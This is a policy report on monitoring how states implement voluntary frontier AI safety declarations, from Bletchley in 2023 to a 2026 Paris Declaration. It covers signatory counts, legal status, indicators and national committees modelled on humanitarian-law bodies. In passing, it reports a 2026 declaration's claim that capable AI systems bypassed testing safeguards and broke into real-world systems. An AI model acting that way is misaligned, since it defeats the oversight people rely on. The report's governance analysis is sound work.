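# Monitoring how states carry out voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety

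## What governments have promised on frontier AI safety

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since November 2023, national leaders or ministers have signed seven international declarations that deal wholly or partly with the safety of these models. The signatory states have promised, among other things, to cooperate on testing and to protect whistleblowers. These are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that are not legally binding.

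Monitoring a declaration means checking what each signatory state has done to carry out each promise in it. The monitor looks for a law, an office, a budget or a working procedure that implements the promise, and records what exists and what is missing. A government can do this for itself, and so can outsiders. The declarations do not assign this work to anyone, which is a large part of the difficulty.

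### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, call the resulting Bletchley Declaration the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. They count 27 countries at the summit, while the declaration lists 28 and the European Union, probably because one count leaves out the host. The signatories agreed that frontier models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to identify shared risks, develop domestic policies in proportion to those risks, and support a network of scientific research. The only date they set was for a further meeting in 2024.

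That meeting took place in Seoul in May 2024 and produced two government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which backed the creation of AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) and cooperation among them. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. China, which had signed the declaration at Bletchley, signed neither. The ministers wanted to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They worded this timing as an ambition, but it is about as close as governments have come to setting a deadline in the whole series of summits.

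The French summit, in February 2025, had a much wider agenda. France and India co-chaired it, according to the heading of the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The Canadian Prime Minister's Office published the English text as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Safety appears in the statement's six priorities only as one adjective in a list of seven. The concrete items are a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and an observatory on energy use. On governance, the signatories only "underline the need for a global reflection", in the paragraph that ThePrint quoted. A monitor could check whether the observatories exist, but the answer would have almost no bearing on frontier AI safety.

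Press reports differed on how many countries had signed the Paris summit statement. The Brussels Times reported 58 (*58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025), while Europe 1 reported 61 "first" signatories (*61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA «ouverte»*). Both counts may have been right when written, since the Élysée told Reuters reporters Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill that more countries could still join in the hours after the event.

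The United States and Britain, the best-known countries not to sign, had nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson told the Guardian that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, Europe 1 reported. A government may therefore decline to sign because it finds a text too weak, so a list of signatories is a poor guide to which governments care about safety.

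In February 2026, 86 countries signed the New Delhi summit text, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Free Malaysia Today. The Indian government had held the text back for a day to collect more signatures. The United States signed this time, one day after the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Signing was consistent with that position, because the text contained no concrete commitment to regulate and instead drew attention to several voluntary initiatives. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the breadth of the endorsement showed how little the text contained. That inference fits the New Delhi text but goes a bit far as a general rule, since the Bletchley declaration had American and Chinese signatures and clearly stated the dangers.

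### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

The two declarations of autumn 2026 are narrower and blunter. In September, leaders headed by those of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also asked United Nations member states to explore a new international institution to set standards and enable verification.

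On 21 September the list under the Call had 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which is probably why *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, while *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives 20 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list. That same week, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

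The Call is awkward to monitor because its signatories make requests and promise very little. A government that signed it and then did nothing has not, strictly, broken a promise. But the second request is addressed to governments, and the signatories are governments, so a monitor can fairly ask whether they have begun to do what they ask of others.

Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and many by video, and the meeting ended with a text that the French presidency published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch title, "Paris Declaration", distinguishes it from the September Call, but it is still easy to confuse with the Paris summit statement of 2025, a different text with different signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives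 the full wording. Its three parts cover a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, the accountability of everyone involved, and the sharing of information and early warnings. Six promises or acknowledgements in it bear on governments, from the publication of evaluation findings to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Sources differ on which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same six. On 10 November, the Government of the Netherlands listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

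Three governments may have joined overnight, since the text remains open to new endorsements. But that would not explain why the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list. The other possibility is that someone in The Hague copied the list of countries at the meeting by mistake. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the Élysée named eight countries whose leaders had joined the meeting, and those eight plus France are exactly the nine on the Dutch list. Japan's signature has some further support, because Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the first endorsers. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the official British account of the meeting, does not mention a signature, which is weak evidence that Britain did not sign.

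It is sensible to treat six governments as certain and three as open until they confirm, and to give the date of the list with any count. The wording needs similar care, because the Canadian copy lacks "and verification" in a sentence where the French and Dutch copies have it, perhaps because Canada posted its copy about an hour before the French presidency did.

Of the six states that certainly signed, all but France had also signed the Call. The other fifteen states that signed the Call, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Spain, are on neither list. The United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting.

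| Text | Who signed | Notable absentees | What governments undertook | Deadline, secretariat or reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None of the leading AI powers | Identify shared risks, build risk-based policies at home, support a research network | None, apart from a further meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Support AI safety institutes and cooperation among them | None |
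| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work towards thresholds for severe risk | An ambition to have proposals before the next summit; no secretariat or reporting duty |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 to 61 countries in press counts, including China | US, UK | Public-interest AI platform; observatories on jobs and energy; little on frontier safety | None |
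| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries in AFP's count, including the US | None that AFP named | No concrete commitment to regulate; support for voluntary initiatives | None that AFP reported |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission (list of 21 September) | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | Requests more than promises: common standards, shared incident reports, access to evaluation | None |
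| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 6 governments on the Canadian list, 9 on the Dutch one | US, China | Six promises or acknowledgements on evaluation, oversight, liability, incidents and whistleblowers | None |

The last column matters most for monitoring, and it is nearly empty.

### What "non-binding" means

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, governed by international law. Whether an agreement meets the last condition depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves in law, whatever the document's title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, because the minutes set out what the two sides had agreed to do. Lawyers therefore look at the wording (treaty drafters write "shall", while drafters of political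 texts prefer "intend" or "recognise"), at any clauses on ratification, entry into force and disputes, and at whether the parties registered the text with the United Nations.

By these tests the Paris Declaration is plainly political. It has no clause on ratification, entry into force or disputes, and company executives signed it alongside heads of government. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can hold it legally responsible and demand that it stop and make good the damage. States have no such legal claim against one that ignores the Paris Declaration, though they can complain. A parliament can still write the promise into a national statute, but the legal obligation then comes from the statute.

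States choose this form mostly for practical reasons. A declaration can be ready in weeks, usually needs no vote in parliament, and can be replaced when the technology changes. It can also include parties that a treaty would leave out. The Canadian list of signatories includes ten companies, and the United States, which opposes global governance of AI, could sign in New Delhi because signing required nothing of it.

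Critics commonly complain about that last advantage. The French safety group CeSIA told the press that the Paris Declaration lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against anything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators and people to follow up, "because it hasn't worked before." His evidence was the record of the AI industry's voluntary standards, which does not show what states do with their own promises. He was objecting to the lack of both penalties and follow-up, and monitoring can provide only the follow-up. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was milder about New Delhi. He told AFP that the most important thing was to have any commitments at all, and that countries should build binding law on top of them.

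### Promises by states and promises by companies

Governments and companies have made separate promises at the same summits, and the two are easily confused. At Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed their own document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They undertook to publish, before the summit in France, the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable and what they would do to stay below them. The governments at Seoul did not commit to producing a specific document by a set date.

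The Paris Declaration contains promises by both developers and governments. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to build in ways of shutting a model down. A developer's failure to do so matters when assessing Norway only so far as the Norwegian government has promised to oversee developers. Other promises are made jointly by "policy makers, researchers and developers", or simply by "we", so a monitor must first decide which part of the work falls to a government.

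### Monitoring and technical verification

In this report, monitoring means checking whether a state has done what it said it would do. Technical verification, by contrast, means checking claims about AI development itself, such as whether a company has trained a model above a certain size, what the chips in a data centre are computing, or whether the model that outside experts tested is the one customers later receive. It requires access to hardware, records of training runs and sometimes the models themselves.

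The declarations make the two easy to confuse. The signatories of the Call want an international institution that can "enable verification", and the French and Dutch copies of the Paris Declaration list verification among the matters on which the signatories want quick results. Neither text defines verification.

If a government has promised to oversee the safety testing of frontier models, a monitor would check whether parliament has given some authority the power to demand test results, whether that authority has staff who can understand them, and whether it has ever used the power. Checking whether the results are true is a separate task, called verification. A state could therefore do very well in the monitor's examination while a developer was deceiving its regulator. The monitor should at least notice if the regulator has no way to detect the deception.

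### From pledge to reduced risk

A declaration is supposed to make people safer in two steps. First, a government that has signed it takes domestic action, meaning it puts in place a law, body, budget, procedure or practice. That action then makes harm less likely or less severe.

To carry out the whistleblower promise, a signatory might open a confidential channel and forbid employers to punish those who use it. If an engineer used the channel to report that her company had skipped a safety test, the authority could step in, and the company could fix a fault before releasing the model. Outsiders could check whether the channel exists, who runs it and what the law forbids, and could perhaps obtain the number of reports each year, but they could not observe the accident that the report prevented.

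It is also hard to tell whether a pledge caused a government to act. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in the same year as it hosted the Bletchley summit, but Ritchie and colleagues present both as responses to the same worry, which the arrival of ChatGPT had heightened. The government would very likely have founded the institute without the Bletchley Declaration, so a monitor who recorded the institute as a result of the declaration would probably be wrong.

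So monitoring mostly covers domestic measures, the middle link of the chain. Some of its findings are quite solid. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the British institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure. These figures compare the two governments' efforts but don't show how much the money reduces risk. Missing measures are easier to interpret than existing ones. A promised whistleblower channel that doesn't exist cannot have protected anybody, but it is harder to tell whether an existing channel has helped, since its reports may go unread.

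### Geneva and Manchester

Two meetings in 2027 could review what the signatories have done. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in June, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration gives that summit anything to review, so the Swiss hosts would have to arrange a review or signatories would have to ask for one.

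The British plans are more recent and more definite. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and on 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* outlines the compact's four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He hopes to have the compact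 signed at the leaders' summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027.

All four guardrails concern AI systems and the companies that build them. Under the outline, experts would check developers, but governments would not have to report on what they themselves have done. American consent is also a problem, because the United States belongs to the G20 and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A compact he could sign might be closer to the New Delhi text than to the Paris Declaration. Burnham has a year to negotiate the compact, which could still include a clause on reporting by governments.

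## Turning a declaration into commitments that can be checked

The Paris Declaration is about a thousand words long, and only a small part of it consists of promises by governments. Before assessing any country, a monitor has to find those promises, separate them from companies' commitments, and write down what evidence would show that a government had kept each one. These decisions can affect a country's result as much as anything its government does, so the monitor should publish them.

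### Splitting the text into single promises

The monitor first chooses one of the published copies as the reference. The choice matters little here, because the words missing from the Canadian Prime Minister's copy are in the preamble and affect none of the six commitments. Canada and France also published French versions, which may help when the strength of an English verb is unclear.

The monitor then splits the text into pieces that each have one actor, one verb and one deliverable. For example, in the sentence on evaluation findings, the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared public repository. This counts as three promises, because a government could publish its findings on its own website without adopting a common format or helping to build the repository. The next sentence lists what the repository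 "could encompass", such as the results of stress tests, and adds no promise.

For each promise, the monitor records who has to act (the addressee), how strong the verb is, what the addressee is to produce, and by when. It also records the baseline, what the state already had in place on the day it signed.

The best worked-out precedent concerns companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split eight commitments made by sixteen AI companies into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the original. Every indicator counted equally in a company's total. The commitment on public reporting had seven indicators and the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws had two, so public reporting counted three and a half times as much, only because the White House had listed more items under it. A monitor of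 governments can avoid this by giving a separate result for each commitment.

None of the six commitments in the Paris Declaration has a deadline. The other entries are as follows.

| Commitment | Addressee | Verb | Deliverable | Baseline question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | A shared framework that builds on existing ones | Which standards and networks did the state already use? |
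| Publication of evaluation findings | "We" | "agree to publish" | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format; a public repository | Did a public body evaluate frontier models, and did it publish? |
| Safety standards under national oversight | "We" | "commit to ensure" | Compliance with standards, oversight by authorities, independent third-party evaluation | Could an authority already demand evidence from developers? |
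| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need to ensure" | Legal frameworks that make clear who answers for the damage, including across borders | What did liability law already cover? |
| Incident reporting and early warning | Policy makers, researchers and developers; for the details, "we" | "are committed to"; for the details, "recognize the value of" | Information sharing and alert systems; common classes of incident | Who already had to report what, and to whom? |
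| Whistleblower channels | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Secure and confidential channels, free from retaliation | Whom and what did whistleblower law already cover? |

"Commit to" and "agree to" are the strongest verbs in the declaration. A government that "recognizes the need" for something concedes that there is a problem but does not promise any particular action. "Note" is weaker still. The signatories of the 2025 Paris summit statement, which appears in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, used it for the safety pledges from Bletchley and Seoul: "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". A commentary on eTrade for all, a digital trade platform, described that verb as "just short of ignoring and far from endorsing".

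Monitors can easily mistake who a commitment applies to. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the signatories had agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models. Only developers made that promise, so a monitor relying on the press report might mark Finland down for failing to do something its government never agreed to do.

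"We" is harder to interpret because on the Canadian list it covers four civil society organisations, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research group. LawZero cannot "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards by anyone but itself. The phrase must mean that developers obey the standards and governments make sure they do. The monitor should record the governments' part as a separate promise and leave the rest to people who track companies.

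The whistleblower channel is the only item in the table that uses a firm verb, applies to governments alone and involves setting something up domestically. The item on damage also applies only to governments, but its verb is weak. All the other items depend on action by companies, researchers or other governments.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, so the monitor has to choose the review dates. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report six months after making a commitment. Applied to the Paris Declaration, that interval would end on 9 May 2027, about a month before the Geneva summit. A second review after a year would come just before the planned G20 summit in Manchester. The preamble's mention of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" gives some support for an early first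 review. But a government that had done nothing by May would not have missed a deadline, because the monitor would have chosen that date.

The baseline needs the same care, because laws already under way can look like results of the declaration. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software, requires member states, including Finland, France and the Netherlands, to change their national law by 9 December 2026, one month after the signing in Paris. Without a baseline, a monitor could record these three countries' new liability laws as early successes of the declaration, although the deadline was set in 2024.

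### How precise the promises are

In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues describe international commitments along three dimensions. Obligation is how strongly a rule binds the parties, precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, and delegation is how much authority the parties give to someone else, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. The dimensions can vary independently, so a non-binding promise can still be very precise.

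The Paris Declaration ranks at or near the bottom on obligation and delegation. Its parts differ in precision, which a monitor can help improve. Abbott and colleagues' scale for precision runs from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to wording so loose that nobody could determine whether a party had complied. The whistleblower promise is perhaps in the middle. It specifies who must offer the channels, who may use them and what protection those users should have, but does not define "systemic risks". The promise on safety standards uses an equally strong verb but is much less precise, because compliance depends on what counts as a "rigorous" standard or a "credible" evaluator.

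Vague wording makes commitments harder to score consistently. In Wang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which seems generous, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Ambiguous wording was a main cause of the disagreements.

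Some of the excerpts were so broad that the scorers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers might have been equally able to defend withholding the point. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion. The Paris Declaration rarely specifies a goal and never specifies the evidence, so the monitor has to decide what evidence would be enough.

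A government that scores poorly on a vague commitment may have understood it differently from the monitor. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) lists ambiguous language among the main reasons why states fall short of treaties they intend to keep. The monitor should therefore ask how the government interpreted the commitment before concluding that it was ignored.

### Structure, process and result

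An indicator is an observable fact that shows whether someone has carried out a commitment. The United Nations human rights office sorts indicators into three types, and its scheme suits AI declarations well. Structural indicators show whether something such as a law or an office exists. Process indicators show whether anyone uses it. Outcome indicators show the results of that use, such as whether developers report serious incidents in time.

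The finding can depend on what a scorer checks. Under the White House commitments, companies promised to share information about risks. All sixteen belonged to a forum for doing so, a consortium around the American AI Safety Institute, so a scorer who checked only whether a forum existed would have reported full compliance. Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven companies that a forum they belonged to shared information on risks, and for only two that they gave non-public information to the government.

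Structural indicators are the place to start, since outsiders can usually check them from public documents and a new office has nothing else to show in its first months. Result indicators take longer to appear and are easier to misread. If a whistleblower channel receives no reports in a year, the country's engineers may have no concerns to report, or they may not trust the channel.

### Indicators for the six commitments

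Membership of a network is a poor indicator of progress on the common framework. The declaration mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which national AI safety institutes compare their testing methods. Canada and France have belonged to it since it launched under an earlier name in 2024, so their membership is part of the baseline. The monitor needs to look for something a government has added since signing, such as staff or a testing method.

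The signatories promised to publish the findings of "our evaluations", so a state that tests no models can keep the promise without publishing anything. Wang and colleagues met the same problem with a commitment to label AI-generated sound and images. Companies averaged 92.2%, the highest score for any commitment, partly because many made no models that generate sound or images and passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. In such cases, "not applicable" is a better entry than a pass. Where a state does run tests, its own officials decide which findings are sensitive, so the monitor should ask for a list of all completed evaluations, including the unpublished ones.

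"Competent national authorities" are supposed to oversee safety standards, but in the European Union the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. France could reasonably name the Commission when a monitor asks which authority is responsible. The monitor should accept that answer, but check what the Commission's office has done and not credit the same work separately to Finland, France and the Netherlands.

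The item on large-scale damage has only two indicators because a result indicator would have to show that victims of a disaster received compensation, which can be tested only if a disaster happens. Heads of government also cannot promise how their parliaments will vote, so a published review or a bill may be the most a monitor can expect in the first year.

Incident reporting has the longest history of the six. The code of conduct from the Hiroshima process, a 2023 G7 initiative, already asks developers to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, in the version published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It mentions dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A developer that reports such things voluntarily is following the older code. The Paris Declaration mainly adds a common way of classifying incidents and the exchange of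 reports between governments. It calls for "timely" information but sets no number of hours, so the monitor can only measure delays against whatever limit each country has set.

Monitors can be most exact about the whistleblower promise, because the gaps in existing law differ between signatories. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of the Act. An engineer who reports a lawful release because they believe it is dangerous may not be covered by either. French law goes further and covers reports of a threat to the general interest, so France may have met much of the promise before signing it. Canada's federal disclosure act covers wrongdoing in the public sector, so it would be of little use to an engineer at Cohere, a Canadian developer. The same new statute could therefore change much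 more in Canada than in France.

| Commitment | Indicator | Type | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework | A named public body has the task of working on it | Structure | Published mandate and staff numbers |
| | That body has contributed to a joint test or method since signing | Process | Joint report that names the body |
| | The signatories have adopted a framework | Result, for the group | Published text with a list of adopters |
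| Evaluation findings | A written policy defines which findings are sensitive | Structure | The policy |
| | The state publishes its non-sensitive findings in the common format | Process | List of completed evaluations, set against published reports |
| | Outsiders can compare findings from different countries | Result, for the group | Repository with entries from at least two states |
| Standards and oversight | An authority can demand test results from developers | Structure | Statute or decree |
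| | It has used the power and drawn on an independent evaluator | Process | Decisions, annual report, the evaluator's declaration of interests |
| | Developers correct the faults it finds | Result | Follow-up inspections |
| Large-scale damage | The law makes clear who is liable, including for harm abroad | Structure | Statute, or an official legal analysis |
| | The government has begun a review or tabled a bill since signing | Process | Terms of reference, consultation paper or bill |
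| Incident reporting | A rule defines serious incidents and names an office to receive reports | Structure | The rule and the office's contact details |
| | The office has exchanged reports or run an exercise with another state | Process | Log entries that both sides confirm |
| | Reports arrive within the national time limit | Result | Times of discovery and of report |
| Whistleblower channels | The law forbids retaliation against people who report systemic AI risks | Structure | Statute that covers employees and contractors |
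| | Qualified staff receive and answer reports | Process | Annual figures on reports and response times |
| | People who report keep their jobs | Result | Court decisions, anonymous survey of users |

### Literal and purposive reading

Two careful monitors could still fill in this table differently if one reads a commitment literally, checking whether the government has done what the words require, and the other reads it purposively, checking whether the government has achieved what the promise was for. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters of treaties start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. This rule does not apply to political declarations, but monitors could reasonably borrow it.

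A monitor who reads a commitment too literally can mistake a sham for compliance. For example, a government could cap developers' liability at a trivial sum. The law would "clarify responsibilities" and give companies the legal certainty that the declaration mentions, but the victims of a disaster would receive almost nothing. The same sentence of the declaration also refers to the interests of those affected, so the monitor can object to the cap without going beyond the text.

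Someone who interprets a declaration by its purpose is tempted to add promises that nobody made. In a post that Stanciuc reproduced, Macron announced that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. But in the Paris Declaration, developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The preamble also cites the September Call for Control, whose signatories wanted mandatory testing before deployment, so the negotiators evidently knew of that demand and left it out. A government should therefore not be faulted under the declaration for failing to make tests mandatory.

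A workable rule is that monitors may use a declaration's purpose to choose between two possible meanings of a commitment and to rule out sham compliance, but not to add a deliverable.

### Weak verbs and promises that no state can keep alone

A monitor who ignored every item worded with a weak verb would drop the one on damage and most of the detail on incidents. Governments would then gain from bland drafting, since nobody would check the subjects on which they had avoided a firm verb. Treating weak verbs as full commitments is no better, because it leads to accusations of broken promises where there was no promise. A government that "recognizes the need" for clearer law has, strictly speaking, kept its word just by signing. Governments also recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and one that explored the matter and decided against it would not have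 broken a promise.

It makes sense to track acknowledgements as well as firm promises, but to describe the findings differently. The monitor rates a firm promise as kept, partly kept or not kept, and records whether a government has acted yet on an acknowledgement. It doesn't add the two kinds of finding into one total.

Joint promises are hard to mark fairly because a single state, such as Norway, cannot establish a common framework alone. If the monitor gives every signatory the same mark for the joint outcome, governments that did nothing share the credit for success, and those that worked hard share the blame for failure. If the monitor marks only individual contributions, every government may score well by sending an official to meetings, even if the framework is never established. The table therefore has separate entries for the group and for each state. A contribution should also leave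 something that others can use, such as a test method, because attending meetings takes little effort.

The monitor must also decide how much agreement makes a framework "common". Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan's signature is still unconfirmed, but other governments may well share her view. They could create several national frameworks that accept each other's test results, and it would be better for the monitor to decide beforehand whether that would fulfil the commitment.

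## Choosing who keeps track: committees, contact points and safety institutes

Several parts of a government share responsibility for the six commitments in the Paris Declaration. Scientists test models, a justice ministry drafts liability law, cybersecurity agencies receive most incident reports, and the ministry that handles employment is often responsible for the rules on whistleblowers. The leader's office, which usually negotiates this kind of text, may do none of that work. Before a government can report on its progress, someone must be responsible for collecting information from all the others.

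### Four arrangements

A lead ministry is the cheapest choice, and roughly the default if a government makes no decision. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) names the obvious candidates in two signatory states: Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, and Karianne Tung, Norway's minister for digitalisation and public governance. Either minister could immediately assign an official or two to keep track of the commitments.

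But neither minister can order the justice ministry to hand over a draft bill. The French candidate is the delegate ministry for AI and digital affairs, which was Canada's partner in a joint statement on quantum technology (Government of Canada, 2026). It would probably rank lower still, because a delegate minister in France serves under a full minister. Such ministries also tend to have the job of promoting the AI industry. Solomon is responsible for an economic development agency too, which gives his officials some reason to describe weak oversight favorably.

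A national committee brings together several ministries and agencies, each responsible for its own part of the work. It has good access to information because its members hold the records. Its authority depends mostly on who chairs it. Members may be lenient with one another because each knows that its own gaps will be reviewed too.

An AI safety institute knows the most about the models and often has test results that no one else in government has seen. But it is usually a unit inside one ministry and has no authority to question other ministries.

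Britain's Climate Change Committee is probably the best-known example of an independent body that reports to parliament on a government's promises. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it sends Parliament a progress report every year, and the government must reply. A similar body for AI would need a statute, a board and its own staff. It would also have a harder job, because the climate committee measures emissions against legal limits, while the Paris Declaration contains no numbers. Using a national audit office would be cheaper. It already has a legal right to see documents, but it chooses its own subjects and might look at frontier AI only once in several years.

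| Arrangement | Access to information | Authority over other ministries | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead ministry | Good on its own work, by request elsewhere | Little | Low | Lowest |
| National committee | Good across government | Depends on the chair | Low, somewhat higher with outside members | A small secretariat and members' time |
| AI safety institute | Best on models and tests, poor on law | Very little | Low where it reports on its own work | Small in money, but it takes scientists away from testing |
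| Independent body | Public sources, and whatever the law entitles it to see | Cannot give orders, but can oblige ministers to reply | High | Highest |

A committee looks like the best starting point for most signatories, because the information is scattered across ministries and a cabinet can usually set up a committee in weeks. Its main weakness is limited independence, which outside members and a duty to publish can only partly fix.

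### The committees on the law of war

Governments have decades of experience with such committees in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. States that join the Geneva Conventions have to pass laws against war crimes, train their soldiers and protect the red cross emblem. Since 1973 many have had a standing national committee coordinate this work, often with help from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

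The ICRC's *National Committees and Similar Bodies on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists 122 such bodies as of January 2026, with 34 in Europe, 31 in Africa, 21 in the Americas, 18 in Asia and the Pacific, 14 in the Middle East and 4 in Central Asia. Of the nine governments on the Dutch list of Paris signatories, all but Norway have one. The total is a poor guide to how much work these bodies do, since it includes a Mongolian council with no formal mandate in humanitarian law.

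The committees vary widely in membership, legal basis and administration. Argentina's has four ministries, which take turns as chair, while Algeria's has more than fifteen ministries, the police, the gendarmerie and the Muslim Scouts. Most committees include the national Red Cross or Red Crescent society. Bahrain's king created his country's committee by decree. Canada's was set up under a 1998 memorandum of understanding; the defence department chairs it and the Canadian Red Cross is its secretariat. Austria's has existed since 1988 on ad hoc mandates and has no secretariat.

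Humanitarian-law committees generally have weak mandates on reporting. Most advise ministers, review laws and spread knowledge of the rules. Among the sixteen listed from Algeria to Canada in the ICRC's alphabetical table, only Cabo Verde's is expressly tasked with presenting periodic reports on implementation, while Burkina Faso's helps write the reports that the country must submit to the United Nations and other bodies. A government that modelled an AI committee on the average humanitarian-law committee would therefore give it no duty to report.

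Australia's committee may be the most useful one to copy. It helps prepare joint pledges for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, a regular meeting of states and Red Cross organisations, and coordinates the follow-up. Those pledges are voluntary, like the Paris Declaration. One pledge encourages states to strengthen their national committee or consider creating one.

There is little information on how committees are funded. The ICRC's *National Committees on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a guidance note on membership, says that committees need funding but does not recommend an amount. It advises giving the finance ministry a seat, because a budget is easier to secure when someone at the ministry understands the committee's work. In many countries the national Red Cross society runs the secretariat and presumably pays part of the cost.

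### What keeps a committee active

The ICRC recommends that a committee have a proper legal basis and members of middle to senior rank, who can commit their ministries but still have time to attend. It prefers to give seats to ministries rather than named individuals, so that a ministry keeps its seat when an official changes jobs. According to the guidance, a committee in the president's or prime minister's office has natural authority, while one in the foreign or justice ministry will probably have a different kind of chair.

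Latin America offers some evidence on this, since Brazil and all eighteen Spanish-speaking countries there now have a committee. Six of the nineteen committees are large, with twelve or more members. Yet people who had served on committees in the region told interviewers that usually no more than five members were active. Large committees cope by dividing the work. Costa Rica's sixteen-member committee has three subcommittees, for legislation, training and cultural property. Peru added four members in 2021 but let only some of them vote, which preserved a core group to take decisions.

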